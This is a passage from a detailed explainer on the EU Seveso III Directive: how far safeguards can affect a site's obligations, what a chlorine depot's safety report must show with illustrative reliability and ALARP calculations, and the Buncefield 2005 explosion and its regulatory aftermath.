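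By June 2011 the member states broadly agreed on operators' obligations, emergency plans and domino effects, but derogations, "in particular for individual establishments", were among the points still open, according to the European Parliament's online file on the law, *Control of major-accident hazards involving dangerous substances*. Negotiators from the Council and Parliament reached an informal agreement in March 2012, and Parliament approved the resulting text by 593 votes to 12, with 6 abstentions. According to the official summary in Parltrack's *Control of major-accident hazards involving dangerous substances*, "References to derogations in the Commission proposal are deleted."

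The summary gives no reason. The Council of the European Union's 2012 press release on the deal, *Council and the European Parliament reach informal agreement on the Seveso III*, lists the main issues as the Directive's scope and Annex I, public rights to information and participation, and the use of delegated acts. It does not mention site exemptions. The Commission's summary of its consultation reports general agreement that the Directive needed no major changes and varied views on specifics, but does not specify which views industry and environmental groups held.

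Two explanations fit the documents. The committee said it was concerned that exemptions should not reduce protection. There was also a dispute over who could change the Directive's scope. The committee wanted Parliament and the Council to decide any major change, and the final text allows the Commission to amend only Annexes II to VI by delegated act, which excludes the list of substances in Annex I. Áder's group, the EPP, announced the deal in *Chemical plants will become safer in the EU* (2012), under a headline that described Parliament's prerogatives as "safeguarded". Deleting the exemptions settled both concerns, but neither Parliament nor the Council published an argument that safeguards should never affect a site's duties.

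Seveso III also dropped the old concession in Article 9(6), which has no equivalent in Article 10, the article that now governs safety reports. Operators therefore get slightly less credit for containment than before, although the 2010 plan was meant to give them more.

### The Article 4 that survived

The present Article 4 covers only substances. Under it, the Commission must assess whether it is "impossible in practice" for a particular substance to cause a release that could create a major accident. This must hold in both normal and reasonably foreseeable abnormal conditions, and a low probability of such a release is not enough. The Commission must do this assessment where appropriate, or whenever a member state asks for one and provides supporting evidence.

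The assessment must rest on at least one of three characteristics. One is the substance's physical form, in ordinary handling and after an unplanned loss of containment. Another is its inherent properties, especially those that affect how it spreads, such as molecular mass and vapour pressure, which indicates how readily it evaporates. For mixtures, the Commission may also consider the maximum concentration of the dangerous ingredient. Chlorine would fail because it spreads as a toxic gas as soon as it escapes. A dense solid that does not easily burn, evaporate or dissolve would have a much better chance of passing.

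The Commission should still take "the containment and generic packing" into account where appropriate, particularly where other EU legislation covers them. The word "generic" matters because an exclusion would apply at every site in the EU, including those with the least careful owners. The exclusion could reasonably rely on a type of packaging that everyone handling the substance has to use, but not on an unusually strong tank at one depot.

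If a substance passes, the Commission may propose legislation to remove it from Annex I, but only Parliament and the Council can adopt it. Member states may keep stricter rules of their own for an excluded substance. The need for legislation makes this procedure slower than reclassification, which can take a substance out of the Directive automatically. Tetraphosphorus trisulphide will leave through reclassification in February 2027, with no new law on major accidents.

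The Commission began preparing to use Article 4. According to EU Monitor's *Seveso expert group (Seveso)*, national experts met on 1 February 2013 to discuss the framework for a "derogation methodology". But at the end of 2020, more than eight years after the Directive entered into force, the exclusions in Article 2 still covered only activities and types of site, such as military establishments and landfills, not substances. No exclusion under Article 4 appears to have been published since then. Lead, which came under the Directive in 2025, seems a plausible candidate in the form of solid ingots, although an assessment would also have to consider its other forms and what would happen in a fire.

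### Credit for whole classes

Lawmakers have nevertheless given some credit for safeguards in Annex I itself, by setting higher thresholds for certain classes of substance. Petroleum is the clearest case. Petrol, diesel and similar fuels share a named entry with thresholds of 2,500 tonnes for the lower tier and 25,000 for the upper. Petrol is normally a grade 1 flammable liquid, so without this entry it would fall into category P5a, where the thresholds are 10 and 50 tonnes. The named entry's thresholds are therefore 250 times as high for the lower tier and 500 times for the upper.

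In its 2016 answers, the European Commission gave two reasons for what it called a "general exemption". It said that the technology and safety systems for petrol and petroleum products are "very much standardised", and that lawmakers did not want the Directive to cover small petrol stations. The second reason is administrative convenience, but the first is a form of credit for safeguards, since each operator may hold more fuel before the Directive applies because the industry as a whole stores it in a well-understood way.

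This credit depends only on what is in the tank, so a fuel depot with a faulty level gauge has the same thresholds as one with three working gauges. The Commission accepts petrol containing up to 5% ethanol as a petroleum product. A blend with more ethanol has to be classified by its own properties, unless it qualifies as an "alternative fuel" by serving the same purpose as petroleum products and being similarly hazardous. Lawmakers added that category to avoid putting renewable fuels at a disadvantage. Pure pentane, a component of crude oil, does not qualify as a petroleum product because the entry is for mixtures of hydrocarbons.

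Packaging can change a site's tier more directly when the substances are explosives. The United Nations transport system assigns explosives to Division 1.4 if their effects would largely stay within the package if they went off. These fall in Annex I category P1b, with thresholds of 50 and 200 tonnes, while most other explosives are in P1a, with thresholds of 10 and 50 tonnes. If the operator knows how much explosive an article contains, it counts only that amount, so a firework's cardboard and casing do not add to the total.

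The classification holds only while the explosive remains in the packaging in which it was classified. If someone removes or changes the packaging, the operator must have the classification re-evaluated or the product tested again. For example, a firework warehouse with 60 tonnes of explosive content in its original Division 1.4 packages is a lower-tier establishment. If staff unpack the whole stock and the explosives then belong in P1a, the site moves to the upper tier, although the quantity is unchanged.

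The Directive therefore allows a safeguard to affect a site's tier, but only on narrow terms. The packaging is part of a tested product, a laboratory can repeat the test, and an inspector can see whether a box is open. Under the 2010 proposal, a national authority would have had to make the much harder judgement of whether conditions at a particular site ruled out a major accident. Inspections would then have ended at any site it exempted.

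### Arguments for and against counting safeguards

Supporters of credit for safety measures can argue first that it is fairer and saves money. A site that cannot cause a major accident gains nothing from writing a safety report about one, and the authority wastes time reading it. Small firms bear some of the cost. The Commission's impact assessment noted that storage sites are often small or medium-sized businesses, because storage needs few workers even when the quantities are large. Exempting harmless sites would also let inspectors spend more time at dangerous ones.

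Counting safety measures when setting a site's tier could also encourage companies to invest in them. If a scrubber could move the chlorine depot to a lower tier, the savings on paperwork would help pay for the scrubber.

That incentive is weaker than it looks, because every operator must already take all necessary measures to prevent accidents. If the depot needs a scrubber, the law requires one in either tier, so credit for it would reward the operator for complying. Credit would make a difference mainly for equipment beyond the legal minimum. It would also weaken the useful incentive to hold less of the dangerous substance, which limits how much can leak even if the valves fail.

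Reducing stocks has drawbacks too. A depot with a smaller tank may need more frequent deliveries, which moves some of the risk onto roads and railways, where the Directive does not apply. An operator may also cut its stock to just below a threshold, which avoids the duties but barely reduces the danger. A quantity rule rewards both responses in the same way as a real reduction in hazard.

The main objection to giving credit for safeguards is that they decay. Delivery records show when the quantity of chlorine on a site changes, but a shut-off valve can corrode unnoticed, a technician can disconnect an alarm that keeps sounding, and the only person who understands the scrubber can retire. An approval granted years earlier would not reflect such lapses in management and organisation, which the Council considered the main cause of major accidents in 1996. Regular inspections might catch the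 decline, but the Commission's proposal would have ended the Directive's inspections at the sites that relied most on containment for their safety.

It is also hard to measure how much a set of safeguards reduces risk. Two European benchmark exercises tested this by having several teams of analysts assess the same plant, in both cases an ammonia storage facility. The Commission's Joint Research Centre organised the first between 1988 and 1990, with eleven teams. The Joint Research Centre and Denmark's Risø National Laboratory coordinated the second, called ASSURANCE, from 1998 to 2001, with seven teams. The teams analysed the plant independently. The coordinators then compared the results and used smaller case studies to trace the differences to particular assumptions, data and methods.

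In ASSURANCE, the teams' estimates of how often the same accident would happen differed by factors of ten and more, and their estimates of the consequences also varied widely. Teams that worked with probabilities agreed fairly well on which accidents mattered most, but teams that judged accidents by their consequences alone could rank them completely differently. If a risk estimate decided a site's tier, an operator might be able to move to the lower tier by hiring a different consultant.

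These results count most strongly against a tier based on the probability of an accident. The 2010 test was narrower, because it depended on whether a major accident was possible at all. Competent analysts would probably agree about a stack of metal or a few isolated drums. They would be more likely to disagree about a large stock of toxic gas behind several layers of protection. The authority would have to decide which combinations of failures were credible and how far the gas would spread, and the teams had differed on both kinds of question. Authorities in different countries could then exempt one site and refuse another just like it, giving some companies an advantage over their competitors.

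The last difficulty is that any tier based on risk would be circular, because the best evidence about a site's safeguards is the safety report, which only upper-tier operators have to write. An operator hoping to take a lower-tier site out of the Directive altogether would have to produce a report that is not currently required.

Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring the full report first and granting relief afterwards, much as the EU's AI Act lets the developer of a model above its threshold argue that the model does not pose the expected risks. Seveso III already grants relief this way for one duty, since an authority that has examined a safety report may decide that the site needs no external emergency plan. But a report describes the site only at the time of writing. For a wider exemption to stay justified, the operator would have to renew its evidence and admit inspectors regularly,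 which would leave it with most of the work the exemption was meant to remove.

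## What the depot's safety report must show

Raising its chlorine stock to 20 tonnes puts the depot in the upper tier, so the operator must submit a safety report before the extra chlorine arrives. The scrubber, automatic valves and second containment wall did not affect the depot's total of 1.05, but they are the operator's main evidence in the report.

Article 10 requires the operator to show that its prevention policy and safety management system are in effect, that it has identified the possible major accidents and taken the necessary measures against them, that its equipment is adequately safe and reliable, and that it has an internal emergency plan. The report must also give the public authorities enough information to write the external emergency plan and to decide what may be built nearby.

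In European Commission guidance (2005), written for Seveso II, "demonstrate" means that the operator must argue its case convincingly, because absolute proof is normally impossible for accidents that have not happened. The Commission also expected authorities to take the information in a report largely as presented and to judge whether the conclusions are credible. Their judgement therefore depends heavily on which accidents the operator chooses to analyse and how well it supports its claims about each safeguard.

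### From the management system to the emergency plan

Annex II sets the report's minimum contents, starting with the management system. The depot's operator would explain who may switch off a gas detector for repairs, how often staff replace the transfer hoses, how they check old pipes for corrosion and how contractors are trained. The operator also needs a procedure for reporting and investigating near misses, especially those where a safeguard failed. If a shut-off valve sticks during a test, staff should find out why, even if no chlorine escaped.

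The operator also has to describe the depot's surroundings, including the terrain and the weather. The 2005 guidance adds maps showing homes, schools, hospitals and transport routes. Terrain matters because chlorine gas is heavier than air, so a cloud stays close to the ground and tends to collect in low places. Outside events, such as a flood or a fire at a neighbouring plant, can also endanger the depot.

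The description of the installation includes the largest quantity of each substance and how each behaves in normal use and in a foreseeable accident. Chlorine and ammonia can react violently with each other, so the operator would need to explain how it keeps them apart.

The analysis of accident scenarios is the core of the report. The Commission's guidance recommends a "bow-tie" diagram, with the loss of containment, such as a burst hose, in the middle. Lines fan out from it to the possible causes on the left and the possible outcomes on the right. Bars across the lines on the left mark safeguards that prevent the release, and bars on the right mark those that limit the harm. A line without a bar shows a route to an accident that has no safeguard. The operator must also map the areas an accident could affect, review past accidents with the same substances and processes, and name the specific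 measures it has taken to prevent a repeat.

Nobody has set the number of scenarios a safety report needs. *The Role of Safety Reports in Preventing Accidents* (Gilbert, Aho and colleagues, 2012) describes a survey with 18 responses, mostly from national authorities, and a seminar at which inspectors from across Europe worked through example sites. The inspectors expected from 2 to 200 scenarios in a report. Those who discussed a tank farm wanted about 20, while the average in Finland was between 3 and 10.

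The operator then describes its safeguards, which authorities weigh differently. According to the European Commission, authorities almost always accept passive equipment, such as a containment wall, because it works without being activated. They may accept active equipment, such as an automatic valve, if the operator shows that it is effective and reliable. They usually give no credit to human action when it is the only protection. The depot's second wall therefore needs less evidence than its shut-off valves, and authorities would probably not accept a plan that relies on an alert employee reaching a tap in time.

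Last, the report must show that the operator has an internal emergency plan. Annex IV of the Directive requires this plan to name the people who can activate it and explain how they will warn everyone on the site and alert the authority responsible for the external plan. The operator must consult its staff, including long-term contractors, when it writes the plan.

### One leak and four versions of the safeguards

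A single scenario shows what better equipment can achieve. All the figures in it are illustrative. Suppose that the hose that carries chlorine from a delivery tanker to the depot fails 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. An automatic valve should then stop the flow, but it fails 1 time in 100. If it does, an alarm should prompt staff to close a manual valve, and this remaining response fails 1 time in 10. A serious release happens only if all three fail:

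0.1 per year × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 per year

That is one serious release in 10,000 years on average. The chance is 1 in 10,000 every year, including the next one. A country with 100 identical depots should expect such a release about once a century.

The operator now installs a shut-off system that fails 1 time in 1,000, a tenth as often as before. The frequency of a serious release falls to 0.00001 per year, or one in 100,000 years.

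Both results come from multiplying the probabilities of failure, which is valid only if the failures are independent, meaning that the staff are no more or less likely to fail when the automatic valve has failed. In practice, one fault often disables several safeguards. A power cut might stop both the valve and the alarm, or the same technician might have set both wrongly.

Suppose the depot's original valve and its alarm rely on the same gas detector, and a faulty detector causes half of the valve's failures. The valve still fails 1 time in 100, but in half of those cases the alarm doesn't sound either, so the staff don't respond. The chance that both lines of defence fail is then 0.005 + (0.005 × 0.1) = 0.0055, instead of 0.001. A serious release becomes 5.5 times as frequent, about once in 1,800 years.

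Buying a better valve would hardly help in this case, because even a perfect one could not close without a signal from the detector. Serious releases would still happen once in 2,000 years. Giving the alarm its own detector, of a different type and on a separate power supply, would restore the original figure of once in 10,000 years.

| Safeguards | Average time between serious releases | Upper-tier health sum |
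|---|---|---|
| Original valve, independent alarm | 10,000 years | 1.05 |
| Valve ten times as reliable, independent alarm | 100,000 years | 1.05 |
| Original valve, alarm on the same detector | About 1,800 years | 1.05 |
| Perfect valve, alarm on the same detector | 2,000 years | 1.05 |

The last column is the same in all four cases, so the depot is always in the upper tier, even though serious releases are about 55 times as frequent in the worst case as in the best.

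The Commission's 2005 guidance covers common causes of failure only indirectly. Under it, the operator should explain how it decided how much redundancy (having spares), diversity (using different types of equipment) and separation its safeguards need. An assessor would probably find the shared detector by asking what each safeguard depends on, but could miss it by reading only the reliability figures.

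### Why the numbers are optional

The Directive does not require an operator to do any such calculation. Under Annex II, the report must describe the possible scenarios and either their probability "or the conditions under which they occur". The European Commission explained in its 2016 answers that this wording accommodates member states' different approaches, and that the Directive favours neither option.

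France has used that freedom to ask operators to place scenarios in probability classes, a system it adopted after the Toulouse explosion of 2001. *New guidance for COMAH Seveso safety reports*, from the engineering consultancy Byrne Ó Cléirigh, describes Irish national guidance that puts more emphasis on quantitative criteria without requiring every operator to carry out a full quantitative risk assessment. Several operators in Ireland use layers of protection analysis, which multiplies the frequency of an initial failure by the chance that each safeguard fails, as in the hose calculation.

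According to Gilbert and colleagues, Sweden did not always require a risk assessment. Claes Petersén, who presented the Swedish experience at the seminar, wondered whether an authority could demand even a simple table of consequences against probabilities. Other inspectors said they looked only at how severe an accident would be, unless the operator could document that it was highly unlikely.

An analyst who works from consequences would typically take the hose failure from a fixed list of events, assume that one safeguard also fails, and calculate how far the chlorine would spread, with a margin for safety. The result is the same whether the valve fails 1 time in 100 or 1 time in 1,000. The operator's spending on reliability could therefore count heavily in one country's assessment and hardly at all in another's. A valve that closes faster might count in both, because less chlorine would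 escape.

Both methods have weaknesses. Working from consequences can make a careful operator look the same as a careless one. Working from probabilities requires failure data that may not exist, and expert teams have produced very different results for the same plant. The Commission suggested in 2005 that operators could start with a qualitative assessment and do the expensive calculations only where useful. A sensible compromise for the depot would be to describe the burst hose and its consequences in full, and to use numbers mainly to compare possible improvements.

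### How much safety is necessary?

Article 5 requires "all necessary measures" but does not define the phrase. The European Commission took it to mean that the operator has reduced every risk of concern in line with national practice, and accepted that some risk will always remain. It also listed some widely accepted principles. Operators should first try to remove or reduce a hazard at its source, and higher risks call for stricter measures. The depot's operator should therefore consider whether it needs 20 tonnes of chlorine before comparing valves.

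Britain has a more explicit test. Its Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations (COMAH), which implemented the Directive and were kept after Britain left the EU, require operators to take "all measures necessary". The regulator, HSE, interprets this as reducing risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

The test goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a Court of Appeal case of 1949. Lord Justice Asquith described weighing the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner may refuse a measure only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk, so a measure whose burden somewhat outweighs its benefit is still compulsory. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* points out that HSE relies here on a personal-injury claim older than Britain's main workplace-safety law, the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974.

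HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for an earlier version of the regulations and since withdrawn, shows how assessors applied the test. They sorted risks into three bands. An operator had to reduce an intolerable risk almost regardless of cost. For a broadly acceptable risk, following up-to-date standards and good practice was usually enough. For a risk between these two bands, the operator had to answer "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?"

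The second question sometimes calls for a calculation. In 2008, HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1.65 million. Suppose a serious release at the depot would kill ten people and the more reliable valve would last 20 years. With independent safeguards, the valve would prevent 0.00009 releases a year, or 0.018 deaths over its lifetime, a benefit worth about £30,000. The guidance mentions 10 as a suggested upper limit for the ratio of cost to benefit. On these figures, the operator would have to buy the valve if it cost less than £30,000 and could refuse if it cost more than £300,000. Between those amounts, the answer would depend on how close the risk was to the intolerable band.

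This simple version leaves out other benefits, such as avoiding an environmental clean-up. According to HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, the operator must also subtract its own savings, such as lower costs for replacing plant, from the cost before comparing it with the benefit.

If the valve and the alarm depend on the same detector, separating them prevents 0.00045 releases a year. The benefit over 20 years is about £150,000, five times that of the better valve. But an operator that wrongly assumes the valve and the alarm are already independent will calculate that a second detector is worth nothing, and may therefore decide not to spend money on the safeguard that matters most.

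HSE starts from the position that operators must at least follow authoritative good practice, whatever their own estimates of the risk. If separate detectors are standard at chlorine depots, the operator has to fit them even if its analysis suggests they are pointless. This protects against overly optimistic calculations, but it works best for familiar equipment, where the industry has had time to agree on good practice.

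### How the authority examines the report

The authority must examine the report and send the operator its conclusions within a "reasonable period", which the Directive does not define. The 2005 guidance says the conclusions should normally be in writing and that a formal note confirming receipt is not enough. The authority should give its general findings, comment on the examples it checked in detail and describe the deficiencies it found, although nobody expects it to find every error. It can ask for more information, visit the site to check the report against actual conditions, or reject the report and require a new one. If the safeguards are seriously deficient, it must prohibit the use of the site.

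*Guidance to Inspectors on the Assessment of Safety Reports*, from Ireland's workplace-safety authority, the HSA, includes as one criterion whether the operator has a systematic way to identify hazards, assess the risks of both normal and abnormal operation, and decide what controls it needs. An inspector could test this at the depot by following the hose through the whole report. The hose should appear in the description of the installation, a scenario, the maintenance schedule and the emergency plan. The inspector could then ask staff at the site when they last changed it. The seminar participants recommended tracing a few concrete examples in this way, from the hazard to the safeguards.

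Authorities vary widely in how much effort they put into assessing safety reports. Mark Burton of HSE told the seminar that a full British assessment took 12 months and could involve specialists in process safety, control systems, mechanical engineering and the consequences of accidents, with human error as a separate topic. From 2010, if a report had only minor changes, a smaller team could assess it in four months. Sweden usually spent four to five days on each installation, including the inspection. The Swedish figure appears to count working time and the British ones the time from start to finish, so they are not directly comparable, but the difference in depth is still likely to be large.

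The depot must review its safety report every five years and after a major accident at the site. New technical knowledge or lessons from near misses elsewhere may also prompt a review. For instance, if investigators found that a certain make of chlorine hose cracked in cold weather, the authority could ask the depot to reconsider its scenario at once.

Neighbours can read the report too, because the Directive requires member states to make it available on request. If parts are confidential, the operator may have to supply a shortened version. Few people ask for the report, and in the survey by Gilbert and colleagues, only Denmark reported a great deal of public interest. Britain, then still a member state, withheld the reports for national security reasons.

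### Common defects and the question of cost

The same survey is the most detailed evidence on the quality of safety reports, although it was done under Seveso II. About 65% of respondents said that identifying hazards and accident scenarios and assessing risk was a problem. Some complained that the scenarios were unrealistic. In the worst cases, the risk analysis did not fit the plant.

Inspectors often found that a report described the hazards in one place and the safeguards in another without connecting them. Burton also criticised reports that concentrated on personal safety instead of major accidents. At the depot, such a report might spend several pages on gloves and slippery floors and very little on the hose. Zuzana Machatova reported that some operators in the Czech Republic left out dangerous substances. Petersén said that most Swedish reports had "remarkable deficiencies", the middle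 of three grades, so the authority had to ask for more information.

Dagmar Dräger, from the German state of Hessen, said that reports written by consultants are usually complete and well structured, but that they contain errors of detail and operators do not treat them as their own. Longer reports are not necessarily better. German reports ranged from 1 file to 100, and she warned that authorities could end up "drowning in paper". Of the 17 respondents to one question, 12 said that operators' lack of competence was a difficulty, and 7 said the same of inspectors.

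Sixteen of the 17 respondents nevertheless believed that safety reports improve safety. Seven gave examples of better safety management systems, and five gave examples of investment in equipment or infrastructure. But when the organisers used a poster to ask inspectors how the reports work in practice, the most votes went to the statement that companies write them for the authorities.

These are regulators' opinions of a system they run. The survey did not ask operators or compare accident rates at sites with good and bad reports. Gilbert and colleagues recommended research on whether the different national approaches have a measurable effect on safety, and on how much work the reports create for companies. They gave no cost figures, and published ones are hard to find, so it is difficult to judge the complaint that well-protected sites waste money on safety reports. The survey does suggest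 that the benefit depends on the operator doing the analysis itself, since a report that a consultant writes and nobody on the site reads will not change how staff handle hoses.

### When a good report can remove a duty

Article 12(8) lets the authority waive the external emergency plan for an upper-tier site with good enough safeguards. If such a site is close to another member state, Article 14 describes it as "incapable of creating a major-accident hazard beyond its boundary". This resembles the test in the exemption that lawmakers rejected in 2012, but it concerns only effects outside the site and removes only one duty. The operator still needs a safety report and an internal emergency plan, and inspections continue.

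The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) gives the usual grounds for a waiver. Most often, the authority concludes that an accident would not have consequences beyond the site boundary or would not endanger people or the environment. Other grounds are that the dangerous substances are not always present or that nothing vulnerable is nearby. A remote site can therefore obtain a waiver because of its location, even if its safeguards are ordinary.

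The more reliable valve would probably not get the depot a waiver. It makes a serious release less frequent, but if it fails, the cloud would be as large as before and could still reach the street. The operator would have a better case if it kept the chlorine in a building designed to hold everything in the tank, particularly since authorities tend to trust passive safeguards such as this. The operator would still have to consider deliveries, because a hose outside the building could release chlorine.

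Between 2019 and 2022, an average of 96% of upper-tier establishments had either an external plan or a waiver. The European Commission does not separate the two, so the figure does not show how many sites had persuaded an authority that they needed no plan. The other 4%, about 190 sites, had neither, so the authorities were either breaking the law or had made reporting mistakes.

Public authorities must test external plans at least every three years, but in 2022 they had not done so for 21% of existing plans. They mostly blamed the COVID-19 pandemic, and some also cited a lack of staff or money, or said that they had not received the information they needed. Kristine Jousimaa told the 2011 seminar that the quality of external plans in Finland had ranged from good to very poor when the rescue services had only the text of the law to guide them, and that the interior ministry had therefore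 introduced a common template in 2010.

An untested emergency plan matters most when the safety measures on the site have all failed. The depot's operator can maintain its valves and train its staff, but it cannot make the fire service practise evacuating the neighbouring school. Member states will next report in 2027, covering 2023 to 2026, and their figures should show whether the drop in testing ended with the pandemic.

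## Buncefield 2005, when reported safeguards failed

Early on 11 December 2005, petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hemel Hempstead, north-west of London. The vapour exploded and started a fire that burned for five days. The site was in the upper tier, and its operator had submitted a safety report under Britain's COMAH regulations. But both safeguards that should have prevented the overflow were out of action.

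Three companies ran neighbouring upper-tier sites at the depot. The petrol escaped from the site operated by Hertfordshire Oil Storage Ltd (HOSL), a joint venture between the oil companies Total and Chevron. HOSL had no employees, so Total's staff ran the site. HOSL had consent to store 34,000 tonnes of petrol and 15,000 tonnes of kerosene, according to *The Buncefield Investigation* (2006), the first progress report from the independent Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board, which supervised the inquiry.

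### From the stuck gauge to the explosion

HSE and the Environment Agency together act as the COMAH competent authority for England. They published their account of the causes, *Buncefield*, in 2011, after the criminal trials.

Tank 912 could hold 6 million litres of petrol, or roughly 4,500 tonnes. At 18:50 on the Saturday, it began to fill from a pipeline at about 550 cubic metres an hour. A gauge displayed the level in the control room and was meant to trigger three alarms, each at a higher level than the last. At 03:05 the gauge stuck. For the next two and a half hours the screen showed a constant level while the petrol kept rising, so none of the alarms sounded. The supervisors were used to waiting for the alarms before they acted.

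A separate high-level switch should then have sounded another alarm and closed the valves on the incoming pipelines, but it did not respond. By 05:37 petrol was spilling from vents in the tank roof. The investigation board had earlier calculated that the overflow began at about 05:20, but the later time better fits the competent authority's estimate that "over 250 000 litres" escaped. At the recorded pumping rates, about 250,000 litres would have escaped between 05:37 and the explosion at 06:01, compared with about 400,000 litres from 05:20.

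In its initial report of July 2006, the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board explained how the spill turned into a cloud. A plate on the roof and a stiffening ring around the tank broke the falling petrol into droplets, which evaporated quickly. The petrol was a winter blend with about 10% butane, which made it especially volatile. The evaporation chilled the damp air and produced a visible ice mist. The mixture was heavier than air, so it filled the bund, the walled enclosure around the tank, and then flowed over the top. Cameras showed the mist leaving the bund at 05:38. By 05:46 it was about 2 metres deep, and by 05:50 it was leaving the site.

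Tanker drivers and people outside the depot noticed the cloud and alerted the staff. At 06:01 somebody pressed the fire alarm button, which also started the firefighting water pump. A spark from this pump, itself an emergency safeguard, probably ignited the vapour. The explosion destroyed the pumphouse on which the whole depot relied for water.

The blast was much stronger than experts would have predicted. A standard method gave a pressure of 20 to 50 millibars above normal in the car parks next to the site, but the board's best estimate of the actual figure was 700 to 1,000 millibars. The fire engulfed more than 20 tanks, and firefighters used 68 million litres of water and 786,000 litres of foam concentrate.

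Nobody died, but 43 people were injured and about 2,000 had to leave the area. The board initially described none of the injuries as serious, but five years later the competent authority wrote that some people had still not fully recovered. The explosion happened on a Sunday morning, when the neighbouring industrial estate, where about 16,500 people worked, was quiet. It destroyed the premises of 20 businesses there. The Environment Agency's *Buncefield 20 years since the incident that changed how we regulate* (2025) puts the total cost at more than £1 billion, the highest for any industrial accident in the UK. Businesses outside the depot claimed about half of that from insurers, according to The MJ's *Buncefield's explosive £1bn cost*.

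### Why the gauge and the switch failed

The gauge had stuck 14 times, about once a week, since 31 August, when Tank 912 returned to service after maintenance. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle. At other times they called Motherwell Control Systems, the contractor that maintained it, but nobody found the cause. The supervisors did not enter the failures in the site's electronic defect log, so the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck.

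Motherwell had also installed the high-level switch, in July 2004. Raising the switch's test lever set off the alarm circuit, just as a full tank would. The tester then had to padlock the lever in the horizontal position, because the switch stopped working if the lever dropped any lower. The lower position was useful only in tanks where the switch had to detect a low level.

The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, had not explained this to Motherwell or HOSL. Motherwell's staff apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering, and installed the switch without it. After a test, the lever could be left in the lower position or fall into it, leaving the switch inoperative even though it had passed.

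Supervisors in the control room had little chance of catching the mistake. Their single screen could show only one tank fully at a time, and that night the display for Tank 912 was behind several others. The screen had an emergency stop button, but nobody had ever connected it, and some supervisors did not know this. Supervisors also could not see how fast petrol was flowing into Tank 912's pipeline, so they did not know that the flow rose from 550 to about 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion.

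The supervisors worked 12-hour shifts, sometimes for seven days in a row. They used an alarm clock as an extra reminder that a tank was nearly full, and one of them had asked for a second high-level switch because the gauges were unreliable.

The gauge and the switch were separate devices, unlike the valve and alarm at the chlorine depot, which relied on one detector. An assessor could reasonably have counted them as independent safeguards, but the same contractor looked after both, and the same managers failed to follow up faults in either. HOSL had also accepted long periods without a working switch, including at least nine months on Tank 911, a busy petrol tank.

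### HOSL's safety report

The COMAH Competent Authority found several places where HOSL's safety report did not match the site. HOSL claimed to comply with industry codes, but the joints in three of its bunds lacked the sealing strips and fire-resistant materials that the codes required. Staff had already seen some of the joints leak. During the fire, the joints failed, and fuel and contaminated water ran out. Some of the liquid reached the groundwater through drainage pits that were missing from the safety reports and emergency plans.

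HOSL's list of critical parts also had no clear rationale, although according to the report the company had reviewed it on the basis of a risk assessment. The report required a formal assessment whenever the company replaced critical equipment, but nobody did one when Motherwell fitted the new switch. An assessment might have revealed what the padlock was for.

A contractor had written the report, and HOSL's board, which met only twice a year, never scrutinised it. The competent authority described parts of it as "aspirational".

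In its account, the authority does not quote what HOSL wrote about overfilling a tank. According to the investigation board, operators and regulators planned for a pool of burning fuel held inside a bund. At Buncefield they had considered a vapour cloud from loading road tankers, but judged that a large pool fire would be more dangerous to people outside the site. They did not think a huge vapour cloud from a storage tank was credible enough to plan for.

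HSE's *Buncefield Explosion Mechanism Phase 1 (Volumes 1 and 2)* adds that no earlier hazard assessment of the depot would have anticipated such a severe explosion. A better safety report would therefore probably not have predicted the blast. But overfilling a tank is much more ordinary, and a careful review of the switch could have prevented the explosion even if nobody had foreseen its strength.

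### An unfinished assessment

HOSL's site entered the upper tier in July 2002, when Britain changed its regulations, and its safety report was due a year later. By the time of the accident, almost two and a half years after that deadline, the authority had not finished assessing the report, although the usual time was 12 months. Participants in a workshop organised by the Commission's Joint Research Centre wondered whether HSE had too few staff, set very demanding standards or gave the work a low priority, according to the centre's tentative notes, *Highlights of our Buncefield Discussion* (2018).

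The delay mattered because inspectors used the assessment to plan their visits. But finishing it might not have exposed the faults. The authority had completed its assessment for the neighbouring British Pipeline Agency (BPA) site, yet a bund built there in 2002 also lacked the sealing strips in its joints and also leaked extensively during the fire.

The authority's account of the causes concentrates on the companies, and what inspectors had checked at the site is less clear. The account does not describe any inspector testing the switch or asking how often the gauge had stuck. The failures were missing from the defect log, so an inspector would have had to ask the supervisors about them, or watch a test of the switch and check the position of the lever afterwards. Independent auditors who had visited the site looked at whether management systems existed, not whether staff used them.

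The investigation board reviewed the regulators' performance in a separate 77-page report with 38 recommendations. In SHP's *SHE11* (2011), Roy Tozer, a lawyer who had represented Total, argued that the report should be made public. HSE's *Buncefield response* now lists a report by the board on HSE's policies and procedures among the documents in the National Archives. The workshop participants believed that inspectors had missed design flaws and unsafe practices in the control room, although their notes include no inspection records to support this.

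### Changes to tanks, safety reports and planning

In February 2006 the competent authority sent a safety alert to about 1,100 operators covered by the regulations. By July it had visited all 108 fuel depots that held enough fuel to be covered. HSE also warned operators about the test lever, and TAV added a pin to stop the lever from dropping below the horizontal.

The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* (2007) contains 25 recommendations. According to Process Engineering's *Buncefield board demands major safety changes*, the board wanted operators to install highly reliable automatic systems to prevent overfilling, and to improve how they tested them. It also asked regulators and operators to agree a common method for deciding how reliable each system must be, taking into account the number of people nearby,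 the reliability of the gauges and how closely staff monitored the filling. In 2009 a group of regulators, companies and trade unions published standards that covered all 25 recommendations.

The authority also expected operators' risk assessments to cover fires in several tanks at once and the large volumes of contaminated water that firefighting produces. HOSL had left out fires in several tanks, although it knew they were possible. The authority wanted operators to treat bunds as safety-critical equipment and to compare them with current standards in the safety report. HSE's *Highly flammable liquids*, a guide for safety report assessors, made petrol a special case with separate instructions. IChemE now advises that a vapour cloud explosion in still air may be the dominant risk at liquid fuel terminals, although planners before 2005 had not considered one from a storage tank credible.

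Planning advice had relied on the same assumption. The local council had to consult HSE about new developments within 190 metres of the depot, a distance based on a pool fire. The vapour cloud spread to a diameter of about 360 metres, and the main explosion was centred on office car parks outside the fence. HSE began reviewing its advice in 2006 and later published research on new planning arrangements around large petrol depots, including the risk of one accident harming many people.

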